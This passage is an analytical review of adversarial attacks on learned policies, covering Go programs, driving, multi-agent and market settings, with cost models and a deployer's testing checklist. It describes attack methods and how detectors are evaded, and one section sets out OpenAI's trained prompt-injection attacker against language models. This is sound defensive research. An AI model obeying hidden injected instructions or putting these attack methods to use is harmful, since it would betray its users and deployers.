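Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. They trained it only on games it played against itself, so it could not have picked up the weakness from KataGo's games. Training took 563 GPU-days, and the program was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. They estimated that it played at the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

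The original cyclic attacker, which had never played this program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This further training took almost three-quarters as much compute as the victim's own training, not counting the compute used to train the original attacker. That proportion was much higher than in the attacks on KataGo, but the victim had also received far less training than KataGo.

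The transformer became vulnerable early in its training and showed no sign of recovering. A small convolutional network trained the same way was also highly vulnerable to the new attacker, which had trained only against the transformer. These results count against the idea that convolution alone causes the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains against a copy of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both copies misevaluate.

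*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), by another group, describes ResTNet, a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, the cyclic attack's probability of success fell from 70% to 24%. Accuracy at recognising ladders also rose, from 59% to 80% on a collection of human games. Ladders, like rings, can stretch across the whole board, so the network seems to have become better at judging distant connections.

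However, the test of the cyclic attack was not adaptive, because an attacker in a recorded game cannot adjust to a new opponent. This matters because the vision transformer would have looked far safer than ResTNet if judged only by the old attacker's 2.5% success rate.

KataGo's developers released transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, has adopted the strongest of them and reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that it misreads fewer complicated fights. This is an improvement in ordinary play, and the experiment with the vision transformer gives no reason to assume that the weakness to circular groups has gone. Only a new attack on these networks could show whether it has. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with. According to Lantz's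 *go lives*, members of an online computer Go group continue to add to the collection of practice positions by looking for ones that KataGo misreads, so that it can train on them.

### Training against many opponents

If self-play leaves gaps because the opponents are too alike, training against more varied opponents should help. Gleave and colleagues suggested training against a growing pool of agents, with long periods against each fixed opponent. Czempin and Gleave studied this kind of *population-based training* as a defence in 2022, and Tseng and colleagues consider it promising.

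The methods differ mainly in how they choose opponents from the pool. In *fictitious self-play*, a learner faces all past versions of its opponent equally often. *League training*, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, adds specialist agents. Some train only to beat the main agent, and others look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The main agent trains against every agent in the league.

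*Policy-space response oracles* calculate which opponents a new policy should train against. The method plays every policy in the pool against every other, records the results in a table, and works out the equilibrium of the game in which each player's only choice is which policy to use. It then trains a new policy against that equilibrium mixture and adds it to the pool. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the method adds paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so it adds scissors next. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

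Real games may need an enormous number of policies, and each requires a full training run that may not find the best response. *Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Ding (2026), describes how these methods performed in Street Fighter II, a two-player fighting game. All of them started from a policy that had learned to beat the game's built-in opponent. Two methods that needed less computation trained both players at once, either at the same speed or with one learning much more slowly, as in Liu and colleagues' defence.

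Ding then took the highest-rated policy from each method, froze it, and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost. Each pair of figures gives the results for the players who start on the left and on the right.

| Training method | Millions of training steps | Elo rating | Exploiter's wins |
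|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Both players at the same speed | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| One player slower | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Response oracles | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The exploiters beat every policy at least 88% of the time. They did slightly better against the starting policy, and Ding concludes from this that league training and response oracles make policies more robust. But the two methods that needed little computation gave much the same improvement, and the differences between these four methods are mostly within the variation between repeated runs. League training, in which policies practise against varied opponents, used about 14 times as many steps as the simplest method. It produced much better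 players of this game, but they were hardly less exploitable.

The comparison may be unfair to some of the methods. In theory, fictitious self-play and response oracles approach an equilibrium through a mixture of policies, but Ding tested only the best single policy from each. An exploiter might have done worse against an opponent that switched policies between rounds. Still, most owners would deploy a single network, so the result is relevant to them.

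Ding reports how often the exploiters won but not how much training each one needed. If the league's policies took ten times as much training to beat, league training would be a useful defence despite the exploiters' 94% win rate. Timbers and colleagues recommended measuring the training needed as well, and that measure would have been especially informative here because nearly all the win rates are close to 100%.

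The exploiters may also have won partly by playing better. The game's built-in opponents, rated 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right, beat most of the trained policies, so a more skilful player could have done so too. But human testers found that they could beat the policies fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and throwing low kicks at the right moments, a simple trick that looks more like exploitation.

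Other methods are designed to reach an equilibrium more directly. Tseng and colleagues mention *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which has produced programs that beat professional poker players, and DeepNash, which approximates an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a much larger game tree than Go. They think training with DeepNash's method or response oracles might find the cyclic attack and remove the vulnerability. This is still a proposal, and beating professionals would not confirm it, since KataGo had also beaten them despite being vulnerable to the attack.

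### Driving and language models

As with other defences, a driving policy's claimed robustness depends on whether it was tested against adaptive attacks. It also depends on whether the attacker was another driver. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* uses an adversary that alters the car's observations. To find out whether its defence also holds against other road users, a researcher would have to freeze the trained policy and train a new attacking car against it.

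Such a test also needs careful scoring. Under the fault rule in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a new attacker could make a sound defence look like a failure by pulling in front and braking. Outside driving, Spooner and Savani's market makers passed this kind of test in a much simpler problem, but Gavin and Bronz's drone pursuers were never given one.

The largest published effort of this kind concerns language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker to carry out *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file so that a model reading it obeys them. OpenAI trained the attacker alongside a varied group of defending models, because an attacker facing only one defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, while a group pushed it to look for each model's particular weakness. OpenAI then used the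 resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. On scenarios held out from training, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts, a lower rate than against earlier models. The test was partly adaptive, because the attacker could try messages on GPT-5.6 and revise them. But the paper does not report training a new attacker against the finished model, the step that defeated the defences in Go, and it describes robustness as "far from solved". The experiment supports training against varied opponents when the budget is very large. It is weaker evidence that this would protect a car or a trading program, whose attacker acts through movements or orders and may succeed by changing the situation itself. A language model, by contrast, can in principle ignore a hidden instruction and carry on with its task.

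## Which assumptions about the attacker are realistic

The attackers that kept beating KataGo's defences could play the victim as often as they liked and run its network while planning their moves, and the victim stayed the same until they had finished. Few real attackers have all these advantages. A deployer that overestimates its attackers will add protection it doesn't need, but if it underestimates them, a well-tested defence may fail in use.

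### Taking part

It is usually realistic to assume that the attacker can take actions that the victim will respond to. Anyone can join a public Go server, open a brokerage account or drive on a public road, and nobody fully controls who else flies in contested airspace. Industrial control is the main exception, because an outsider can usually influence the controller only in the ways a customer or supplier can.

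The attacker also needs to recognise the victim and see how it reacts. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls a machine-learning system *invisible* if its ordinary users may not know whether, when or why it acted. It gives Facebook's spam defence as an example. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which part of the system caught it, and the same post may get a different response next time.

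A robotaxi is much easier to study because attackers can recognise it and watch it brake. Markets fall in between. The two Norwegian day traders saw Timber Hill's name on their trade confirmations, but on an exchange that hides the other party's name, they would have had to recognise the program from its orders alone.

### How long the victim stays the same

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai et al., 2024) argues that frozen policies are normal on physical machines, because a robot that keeps experimenting after deployment may break down or crash. Even if the manufacturer offers updates, they may come months or years apart, and until the next one, the same attack works against every customer's machines.

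The victim has to stay the same only long enough for the attacker to develop the attack and use it. Training the blocker that beat the simulated runner took eight hours, so weekly updates to the victim would still leave the attacker most of the week to exploit it. The cyclic attack on KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days, or about three weeks on 100 GPUs, so monthly updates would leave little time to use it.

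An update also has to remove the weakness. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) recommends regular retraining, for example every quarter, because an attack loses its value once the model has changed enough. But new versions of the ring attack still beat KataGo after 17 months of updates. Ma and colleagues also found that fine-tuning their victims against the attack or combining several policies reduced the damage only moderately.

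Some deployed policies keep learning from their encounters. This makes them less stable targets, but an attacker may be able to poison their training by arranging some of those encounters, without breaking into any system.

### Practice and copies

Most published attacks need far more practice than a stranger could get against a deployed system. If real robotaxis made ten decisions per second, a driver would need 23 days of continuous interaction with them to match the blocker's 20 million training steps, or 100,000 encounters of 20 seconds each. Peng and colleagues, whose attacker controls bystanders, needed 2 million training episodes on one StarCraft map, even after a reward model cut the number from 18 million. At 30 seconds an episode, this would take nearly two years in real time.

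Thousands of practice rounds are therefore realistic only if the attacker has a copy of the victim, a good simulation of it, or a way to play against it as often as they like. Anyone can download KataGo. An attacker could also buy a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and drive at it on private land, although this would give them hundreds of attempts rather than millions. They couldn't do the same with a Waymo, because the company doesn't sell its cars. A military drone is harder to get, but an enemy who recovers a crashed one may also recover its policy.

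Raff and colleagues think most companies don't need models that resist adversarial attacks, but they make an exception for models that customers can take apart. They cite the antivirus program Cylance, which used a list to recognise harmless files. People extracted the list from the product and added items from it to malicious files, which the program then classified as harmless.

An attacker without a copy of the victim's policy could try to train a replica from recordings of its behaviour. Raff and colleagues consider this kind of theft unlikely, because a thief could usually build their own model with similar effort, and a stolen copy is never better than the original. Their argument applies to someone who wants to use the model, but someone who wants to beat it needs to reproduce its mistakes, which they can't do by training a different model well. A replica may not reproduce those mistakes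 either, because the ones most useful to an attacker occur in rare situations, and recordings of ordinary behaviour contain few examples of them.

### Attackers with a partial view

Go players see the whole board, but a driver can't see round a lorry and a trader doesn't know what rivals own. Ma and colleagues tested whether an attacker can succeed with similarly incomplete information. Their victims were teams of simulated predators chasing faster prey across a flat map with obstacles, and the attacker controlled the prey. The researchers restricted the prey's view of the predators in three ways: deleting observations at random, limiting how far the prey could see, and adding a forest that hid anyone inside it.

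The SUB-PLAY method trains a separate policy for each number of predators the prey might see. With three predators there are four cases, some of them rare. In one setup, the prey saw all three predators 65% of the time and none only 4% of the time. A policy for a rare case would have little experience to train on, so the method adds some from similar cases. During the attack, each prey counts the predators it can see and switches to the matching policy.

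The predators' performance, measured by how often they caught the prey and collided with it, fell to 52% of its normal level with random gaps, 56% with limited range and 59% with the forest. The attack still worked when the prey couldn't see the predators at all, which suggests that some of its success had little to do with the predators' weaknesses. The prey had learned to run to the edge of the map at full speed and dodge, which is sensible for prey faster than their pursuers, while the "normal" prey used for comparison moved in a straight line until they hit something.

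A better comparison is with prey trained by self-play, which had never met these predators. When observations were missing at random, the SUB-PLAY prey were caught less often than both the self-play prey and prey trained by the older attack method in 47 of 50 settings, so training against the actual victim probably helped. In some settings, the attack worked better with a quarter of the observations missing than with a full view, perhaps because the attacker had less to learn from.

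Peng and colleagues instead handle missing information by giving the attackers a network with memory, which estimates from a partial view how much each step hurts the victim. Training the network requires data that links what the attackers saw to the outcome of the task, and an outsider can often observe that outcome.

These results show that an attacker doesn't need a full view of the environment, at least in small simulated worlds. Wu and colleagues' attacker must see what the victim sees, which is a stronger assumption and rarely holds on a road.

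### Bystanders and compromised teammates

It is usually safe to assume that an attacker fully controls one agent, because that agent is its own car, trading account or game character. Physical machines limit what that control can achieve. A car, for example, can't repeat a manoeuvre to the millimetre. Liu and colleagues' bound covers attackers with only partial control.

The attacker's agent doesn't have to be the victim's opponent. Peng and colleagues trained neutral bystanders that reduced the victim's win rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps. In a simple driving simulator, the bystanders reduced its success by 80% on a motorway and 40% at a junction. The attack became easier with more bystanders and harder tasks. These figures alone don't show how much of the effect came from the bystanders' training, because an extra car can delay traffic just by being there. They still matter for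 deployers who watch only their competitors. The attack requires an environment where outsiders can add neutral agents, such as a road, so it doesn't apply to two-player games.

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) considers an attacker who controls one member of a cooperating team and can't see the other members' networks. A second learned agent, the oracle, works out which action by each victim would hurt the team most, and the compromised member learns to steer the others towards those actions. The attack worked in StarCraft II and in simulated robots, and it was the first to succeed on a swarm of real robots. This is some of the best evidence that attacks through behaviour can work outside a simulator.

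An attacker normally has to hack a teammate, capture it or bribe its operator to take it over. A deployer who owns every robot in a warehouse can treat this as an ordinary security breach. The assumption that an attacker controls a teammate is more realistic when the team includes machines from several owners, or when an enemy can capture one drone from a swarm and send it back.

### "Black-box" attackers with extra powers

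An attack is "black-box" if the attacker knows little about the victim, regardless of what the attacker can do. Recent studies often present their attacks as realistic because the attacker has so little knowledge, but some of these attackers can do things that no ordinary participant can.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) assumes an attacker with almost no knowledge. In its strictest case, the attacker can't read the agents' observations, query their policies or see their actions. However, the attacker can add noise to every agent's observations at every step, chosen to make the agents disagree about where things are. The paper explicitly studies how to use this ability, not how an attacker would get it. It compares the attacker to someone who intercepts a connection or spoofs a GPS signal. Both are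 real threats, especially to drones, but defending against them means protecting sensors and communications.

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reject the assumption that an attacker has unlimited access to the victim's environment. Their attacker learns only by eavesdropping on signals between the victim and its environment, such as a camera feed that a vehicle sends to a server. It trains a substitute network on these signals, then uses that network to design false images. To deliver the images, it must also be able to replace the victim's camera feed.

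In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim a "strict black-box setting", but their attacker can take over any member of the victim's team during training. Once deployed, it alters what a chosen member sees, for example with a patch on its camera. They criticise Gleave and colleagues for assuming control over the target's actions, which they call rare in practice. This misdescribes Gleave and colleagues' robot experiment, in which the attacker controlled only its own blocker, not the runner.

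*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker that deletes some of the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses one. In the largest poker game tested, the victim lost an average of 3.00 per hand when a trained attacker chose the deletions, 0.63 when the deletions were random, and 0.09 when no moves were deleted. Kujur acknowledges that the attacker needs control of the environment, such as a platform operator has. In a smaller game, hiding the victim's private card from the attacker reduced the loss from 2.30 to 1.71, but the attacker still had the unusual power to delete moves.

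Ordinary participants can sometimes take options away too. Two lorries can box a car in, and a trader can buy all the shares on offer at a given price. But they can only do this through moves the environment allows. A poker player, for example, has no legal way to stop another player from raising. When participants do take an option away, the victim can see the result and respond.

### What an attack costs

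Wang and colleagues measured their training in V100 processor time, and the price of renting a V100 varies by provider. The table assumes a round $1 per hour and also shows the cost at $3.

| Attack on KataGo | GPU-days | At $1 per hour | At $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing attack | 20.4 | $490 | $1,469 |
| Cyclic attack | 2,223 | $53,352 | $160,056 |

The passing attack is cheap enough for a hobbyist. The cyclic attack would need a large budget, but a hedge fund or an army could easily afford it. Later attackers could also build on it. Training it further to beat KataGo's May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or $7,032 at the lower price.

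These amounts leave out failed experiments and, more importantly, people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues reported at a 2023 conference that only three of the 88 studies of attacks and defences they reviewed gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Language models may reduce that effort. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the reward functions for training an attacker. In each round, GPT-4o proposed four reward functions, the researchers briefly trained an attacker on each, and GPT-4o then picked the best and improved on it. Four rounds took 32 calls to the model. In You Shall Not Pass, attackers trained this way won 80% of the time, compared with 51% for Gleave and colleagues' method. When the victim was a car merging onto a motorway, the success rate rose from 33% to 53%.

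Concentrating the attacker's training on the moments when a mistake would hurt the victim most raised these figures to 85% and 60%. Jiang and colleagues found those moments by replacing some of the victim's actions with random ones and measuring the damage. An outsider could do this only with a copy of the victim. Their attacker also sees the victim's observations. Using a language model therefore saved expert work on designing rewards, but the attacker still needed practice and access. Testing four candidate rewards in each of four rounds also added 16 short training runs.

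Whether an attack pays depends on how often the attacker can use it. Let $G$ be the gain from a success, $L$ the loss from a failure and $q$ the chance of success. If the attacker can make $N$ attempts before someone stops them, the attack is profitable when

$$N\,[\,qG - (1-q)L\,] > C + F,$$

where $C$ is the cost of developing it and $F$ is the expected cost of legal penalties. Suppose a success brings $1,000, a failure costs $50, there is no penalty, and the attack cost $53,352 to develop. If it succeeds 97% of the time, as the cyclic attack did against KataGo at ordinary search levels, it has paid for itself after 56 attempts. If it succeeds only 6% of the time, as it did against Leela Zero without further training, the average gain is $13 and it takes 4,104 attempts. Few victims would fail to notice that many.

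Before fees, the two traders in the Timber Hill case made roughly $45,000 and $30,000 at the exchange rates of the time. Either amount would have paid for the passing attack many times over, but neither would have covered the cyclic attack. Beating a free Go bot earns only a better rating, which may be why researchers found the attack before any cheat did. For attacks on cars, $F$ usually dominates, since a company caught making a rival's cars crash would risk far more than its computing bill. For a state attacking another state's drones, $F$ may be close to zero.

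### The sceptics' case

Attackers have to pay for their methods, so they prefer cheap ones. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" and got two and six results, respectively. They then examined 4,600 of the 9,174 pages that a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords, had marked as uncertain in July 2022. Among these they found 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector.

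The tricks in those 100 pages were crude: 25 pages showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo and 20 had cropped images. Scammers have used similar methods for decades, and none of them requires access to a neural network or any training.

A 2021 contest had similar results. Competitors had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, with ties decided by the number of queries. Four teams achieved perfect scores, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, first considered training copies of the detectors. On Securelist, the company's research site, they explain that this would have needed too many queries, so they relied on "domain expertise and pure chance" instead. They submitted their last entry on day 42. The third-place contestant, who worked alone, used 608 queries but finished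 on day 12, so query counts alone would miss most of the winners' effort.

Real systems also have several layers. Facebook's spam defence checks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for suspicious patterns of activity, and finally evaluates the content of a post. An attacker who can fool the last network still has to get past the other layers, and the first layer blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many research attacks need. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise object that researchers often study models in isolation, although models are parts of larger systems in practice.

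Raff and colleagues add an argument about the defender's budget. Suppose a model has accuracy $A$, a share $p$ of its decisions are under attack, and every attack succeeds. A more robust version loses $z$ in accuracy but treats attacks like any other input. If every error costs the same, the robust version is worthwhile only when

$$z < Ap.$$

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its decisions are under attack, a defense is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, even before counting its extra training costs. The researchers conclude that most companies would do better to make attacks harder in other ways, such as requiring users to register.

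The argument seems strongest for self-driving cars. An attacker can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it or putting a cone on its bonnet, and can wreck it by ramming it. Training an adversarial policy for millions of steps would add little to these methods.

### Where the sceptics are right

The phishing study may have missed some attacks because it covered only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A really successful attack would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

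Their evidence also bears more on how attackers work than on whether learned systems are safe. Blurring a logo exploits a weakness in a learned system, even if the attacker found it by guessing. The players who beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row also used only experiments and knowledge of the game. A weakness that people can find this way should worry a deployer more than one that takes 2,223 GPU-days to find.

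Raff and colleagues' formula changes a great deal if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If a successful attack costs $r$ times as much, the condition becomes

$$z < \frac{Apr}{1 - p + pr}.$$

With $r = 100$ and the other figures as before, the robust version is worthwhile even if it loses up to 48 percentage points of accuracy. The share $p$ isn't fixed either, because attackers repeat attacks that work. An owner who measures $p$ before anyone has found a weakness will underestimate $p$.

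The main reply to the sceptics is that only one person has to do the work of finding an attack. Researchers put in the effort to discover the cyclic attack, and Go players then learned to use it by hand with little effort. An attacker could likewise do the hard work of finding an attack on an open program, then use it against a private one.

This reply holds only if a public system closely resembles the private one. Go programs resemble one another because they train in similar ways on the same game, yet even among them the transferred attack usually lost. Driving systems differ in their sensors, training data and safety checks, and nobody has shown that an adversarial policy transfers from an open driving model to a commercial robotaxi.

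Learning an attack by hand is also less useful when the attack needs split-second timing. This limitation matters less in electronic markets and drone combat, because a computer can carry out the attack.

The sceptics are also right wherever a simple attack achieves the same aim. Training an attack is worthwhile when the attacker has to win rather than disrupt, as in a game or a market, or wants the failure to look like an accident. It may also become worthwhile once the owner has blocked the simple methods.

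### Comparing the settings

*Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm* (Patel, 2021), from the Finnish security company F-Secure, shows how the assumptions apply to FLEXIMAREX, a prototype market where households and companies trade promises to use more or less electricity at a given time. Learned agents called smartbots decide whether to buy, sell or hold energy. The plan was to train them in simulation, offer them to customers by subscription and let them keep learning while in use.

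Patel lists five aims an attacker might have: manipulating prices, holding one participant to ransom, damaging an energy provider, causing a regional blackout and stealing the trading algorithm. The methods given for the first four involve altering a smartbot's data or interfering with its training, so the attacker needs to break in somewhere. The blackout would require compromising many smartbots at once.

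An attacker who is an ordinary trader could take part in the market and see its prices, but not a household's battery level or energy production. They could subscribe to get their own smartbot to practise against. Patel notes that querying an algorithm to copy it could also reveal its strategy, which would help an attacker design a program to exploit it. If the smartbots kept learning, such a program would go out of date, but the trader could also influence what they learn. Of the five aims, price manipulation is the most realistic for this attacker, and ordinary spoofing might achieve it without any training. Patel expects that subtle manipulation would go unnoticed for a long time, because customers leave the trading to their smartbots.

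The table applies the same assumptions to the other settings. The entries are rough judgements, since each setting includes very different systems.

| Setting | Attacker can take part | Victim is frozen | Attacker can practise or get a copy | Attacker sees enough | Attacker controls an agent | Gain covers the cost | No simpler attack would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public game server | Yes | Until the next release | Yes, if the program is public | Yes, in board games | Yes | Rarely | Often true of strong programs |
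| Financial market | Yes | Varies, and outsiders rarely know | Rarely | Orders, but not rivals' holdings | Yes | Possibly | Sometimes; watching was enough at Timber Hill |
| F-Secure's energy market | Yes | No, the agents keep learning | Yes, by subscribing | Prices, but not household data | Yes | Unclear | Doubtful; spoofing might work |
| Public road | Yes | Until the next release | Only with cars on sale | Mostly | Yes, as precisely as a car allows | Rarely, given the penalties | No, if the aim is to stop the car |
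| Contested drones | Yes | Probably during a mission | If the enemy captures one or builds a good replica | Partly | Yes | Yes, for a state | Depends on whether jamming or shooting is cheaper |
| Industrial control | Only as a customer or supplier | Probably, between tested updates | Rarely | Very little | Rarely | Unclear | Doubtful; a break-in gives more control |

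## What a deployer should check

A deployer can find out what resources someone would need to exploit its controller, who has them and how much damage the exploit would do before anyone noticed, but it can't show that nobody will ever exploit the controller. The table gives seven steps for assessing these risks, in order, each with a result that should stop deployment until the team has dealt with it.

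| Step | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|
| 1. List who can influence what the policy observes | An outsider can change an input that the tests will not vary |
| 2. Decide what counts as failure | The team has no way to measure one of the failures on its list |
| 3. Record who can obtain or query a copy | Someone outside may have a copy, and the planned tests assume that nobody does |
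| 4. Train attackers against the frozen policy | An attacker within the stated budget repeatedly causes a listed failure that ordinary participants don't |
| 5. Ask skilled people to beat it | Someone finds a trick that keeps working |
| 6. Attack the policy with its safeguards switched on | An attacker gets past them, or can trigger them at will and gain from it |
| 7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 after every patch or retraining | The version about to go live is not the version that passed |

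### Before the attacks

A deployer should list everyone who can influence the policy, starting from its inputs and identifying who can change each one. A market maker's rivals can alter the order book cheaply by placing and cancelling orders, but they can change how much stock the market maker holds only through actual trades. The list should include people with no part in the task, since a human on the far side of a road was enough to stop Lim and Soh's box-carrying robots.

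Gleave and colleagues note that extra inputs help a policy in ordinary conditions but also make it more vulnerable to attackers. A team can therefore blank out each group of inputs in turn and measure the policy's performance in ordinary conditions. If performance hardly changes, retraining without that group removes one route of attack with little loss of ordinary performance.

The definition of failure should include stoppages and slow financial losses caused by attackers, which are easy to overlook, as well as wrong actions such as a crash. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on predictive AI by three aims: denying people timely use of the system, making it perform badly, and extracting private information. An attacker could block a delivery robot on the pavement, make it tip over, or learn which houses receive valuable parcels. The team should set a threshold for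 each failure, such as minutes of delay or euros lost to one trader, before it sees any results.

Where there is no winner or loser, the human-robustness test from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* helps to separate the policy's mistakes from bad luck. A competent person takes over from the policy at the critical moment, without knowing what comes next. The team has to specify the person's skill level, how much better than the policy the person must do for the failure to count as a mistake, and which opponents the test covers. Without a limit on the opponents, a powerful enough one could make any system fail.

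A deployer should record every copy of the policy, including those in products on sale, in demonstration versions and on contractors' laptops, as well as any service that returns the policy's actions on request. It should also record who can watch the policy for long enough to train a replica. If the deployer is unsure whether attackers could query the policy or a replica, it should let the attackers in its tests query the network. This is easy to arrange because the deployer already has the network, and the test attackers may need less training to find weaknesses.

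### Attacking the frozen policy

The attackers should be trained against the version that will be deployed, with the settings it will use. Tseng and colleagues first trained some attackers against KataGo with move-selection settings meant for KataGo's own training, and saw a large gap between the attackers' results in training and in evaluation. To close the gap, they changed the training settings to match those used in play.

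The researchers also show why a team needs several attackers with different training histories. Two of their attackers began from the same earlier one. The first trained for 1,098 GPU-days against a series of networks up to December 2023 and won 27% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The second trained for only 293 GPU-days, against the May 2024 network, and won 35% against the same December network. The researchers' best guess is that the longer run had found a narrow version of the ring attack that was hard to improve. Some attackers should therefore start from random weights, some from attacks on earlier versions, and some from crude tricks people already know.

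An attacker can also get stuck during training, so a tester who stops when its win rate is low may wrongly conclude that the policy resists attack. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they faced, but the attacker from the ninth round beat all of those versions. In another run, the attacker's win rate collapsed after the training schedule moved it too early from opponents with 128 visits to opponents with 256. The win rate recovered when the researchers moved the attacker back to 128.

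Before treating a failed attack as evidence of security, the team should run the same code against a policy with a known weakness, such as an early version. It should also include ordinary and random opponents for comparison. The attack budget should match that of the most capable attacker on the deployer's list, and the report should state both the computing time and the hours people spent. If the deployer can't match that budget, the report should say that it tested only against attackers with fewer resources.

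Skilled people can find weaknesses that a training run misses, because they know the task and can reason about how the policy works. One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row within four days of public access. Testers should also see the trained attackers' games, because a trick that a person can copy needs far less equipment. It is sensible to pay testers for tricks that work repeatedly, because the deployer learns little from an occasional lucky win.

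Retraining can stop an attack without correcting the mistake behind it. The attacker that used the gift attack was highly specialised in beating KataGo's December 2023 network, but after Tseng and colleagues told KataGo's developer about the attack, he found that older networks also misjudged positions from it. The team should save such situations and test each new version directly on them. It should also train new attackers, because the saved situations cover only known mistakes.

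### Reading the results

Suppose the policy never fails in $n$ independent trials against one attacker. If its true failure rate against that attacker is $p$, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

and this is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The approximation works for large $n$.

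| Independent attempts, all without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in 1,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.30% to about 0.47%. The Clopper-Pearson intervals that Tseng and colleagues use give a slightly higher limit, 0.37% for no failures in 1,000 trials, because half of the 5% error probability is assigned to the lower end of the interval.

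Even a 0.3% attack success rate may be too high if attackers can easily retry. At that rate, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

The trials also have to be independent. A team might run 1,000 trials by repeating 20 starting situations 50 times each. If the starting situation determines the outcome, those count as only 20 independent trials, and the limit is 14%.

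An upper limit on one attacker's success rate doesn't apply to other attackers. The gift attacker lost 200 straight games to KataGo's May 2024 network, which put its success rate below 1.5%, but another attacker went on to win most of its games against that network. More games against the gift attacker would have tightened the limit without measuring how vulnerable the network was to the other attacker.

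The formula also applies to training runs. If five independent runs all fail to produce a working attacker, the chance that another run of the same kind succeeds could still be as high as 45%. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers per victim and tested the best over 1,000 rounds. A deployer who did the same and saw no failures would have strong evidence about that attacker, but would still know very little about what another training run might find. Even 20 failed runs are not evidence that a better training method would fail.

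A report should plot the attacker's success against the computing time spent on the attack, not just give the final win rate. The curve shows how much computing time a successful attack takes and whether the attacker was still improving when the time ran out. Even if the curve is flat by then, the attacker might still improve with more time.

A deployer can also compare how much computation a defence adds for the defender and for the attacker. When Tseng and colleagues raised the defended KataGo's search from 256 to 1,024 visits, the attacker starting from an early stage needed slightly more than four times the computation to beat it. KataGo's owner would have to run four times the search on every move of every game, while the attacker would do the extra training only once.

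After release, averages can hide a successful attacker. Suppose 10,000 people each meet a policy ten times a day, and it fails in 0.1% of encounters, or about 100 times a day. One person then finds an exploit that works nine times out of ten. The daily total rises to about 109 failures and the average to 0.109%, which looks like ordinary variation, even though the policy now fails in 90% of its encounters with that person. A deployer should therefore count a policy's failures separately for each person or agent it meets, and also by the situation that led to them, because an attacker may use many accounts.

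### Safeguards around the policy

No test can rule out a new attack, so the deployer also needs protection that works when the policy makes a mistake. One option is to look for unusual opponents or unusual activations inside the network. The activation experiment on the robots gives some support for this, but it also produced false alarms. It compared averages over 20,000 time steps, whereas a useful alarm would have to sound before the runner fell.

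False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one encounter in 10,000 is hostile, a detector that catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary encounters will raise about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. NIST warns that anomaly detection needs very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, and that trying to achieve both can make a model easier to attack. An attacker who can practise against the detector may also learn to look normal. Detection is therefore better suited to choosing which encounters staff should review than to stopping the system automatically.

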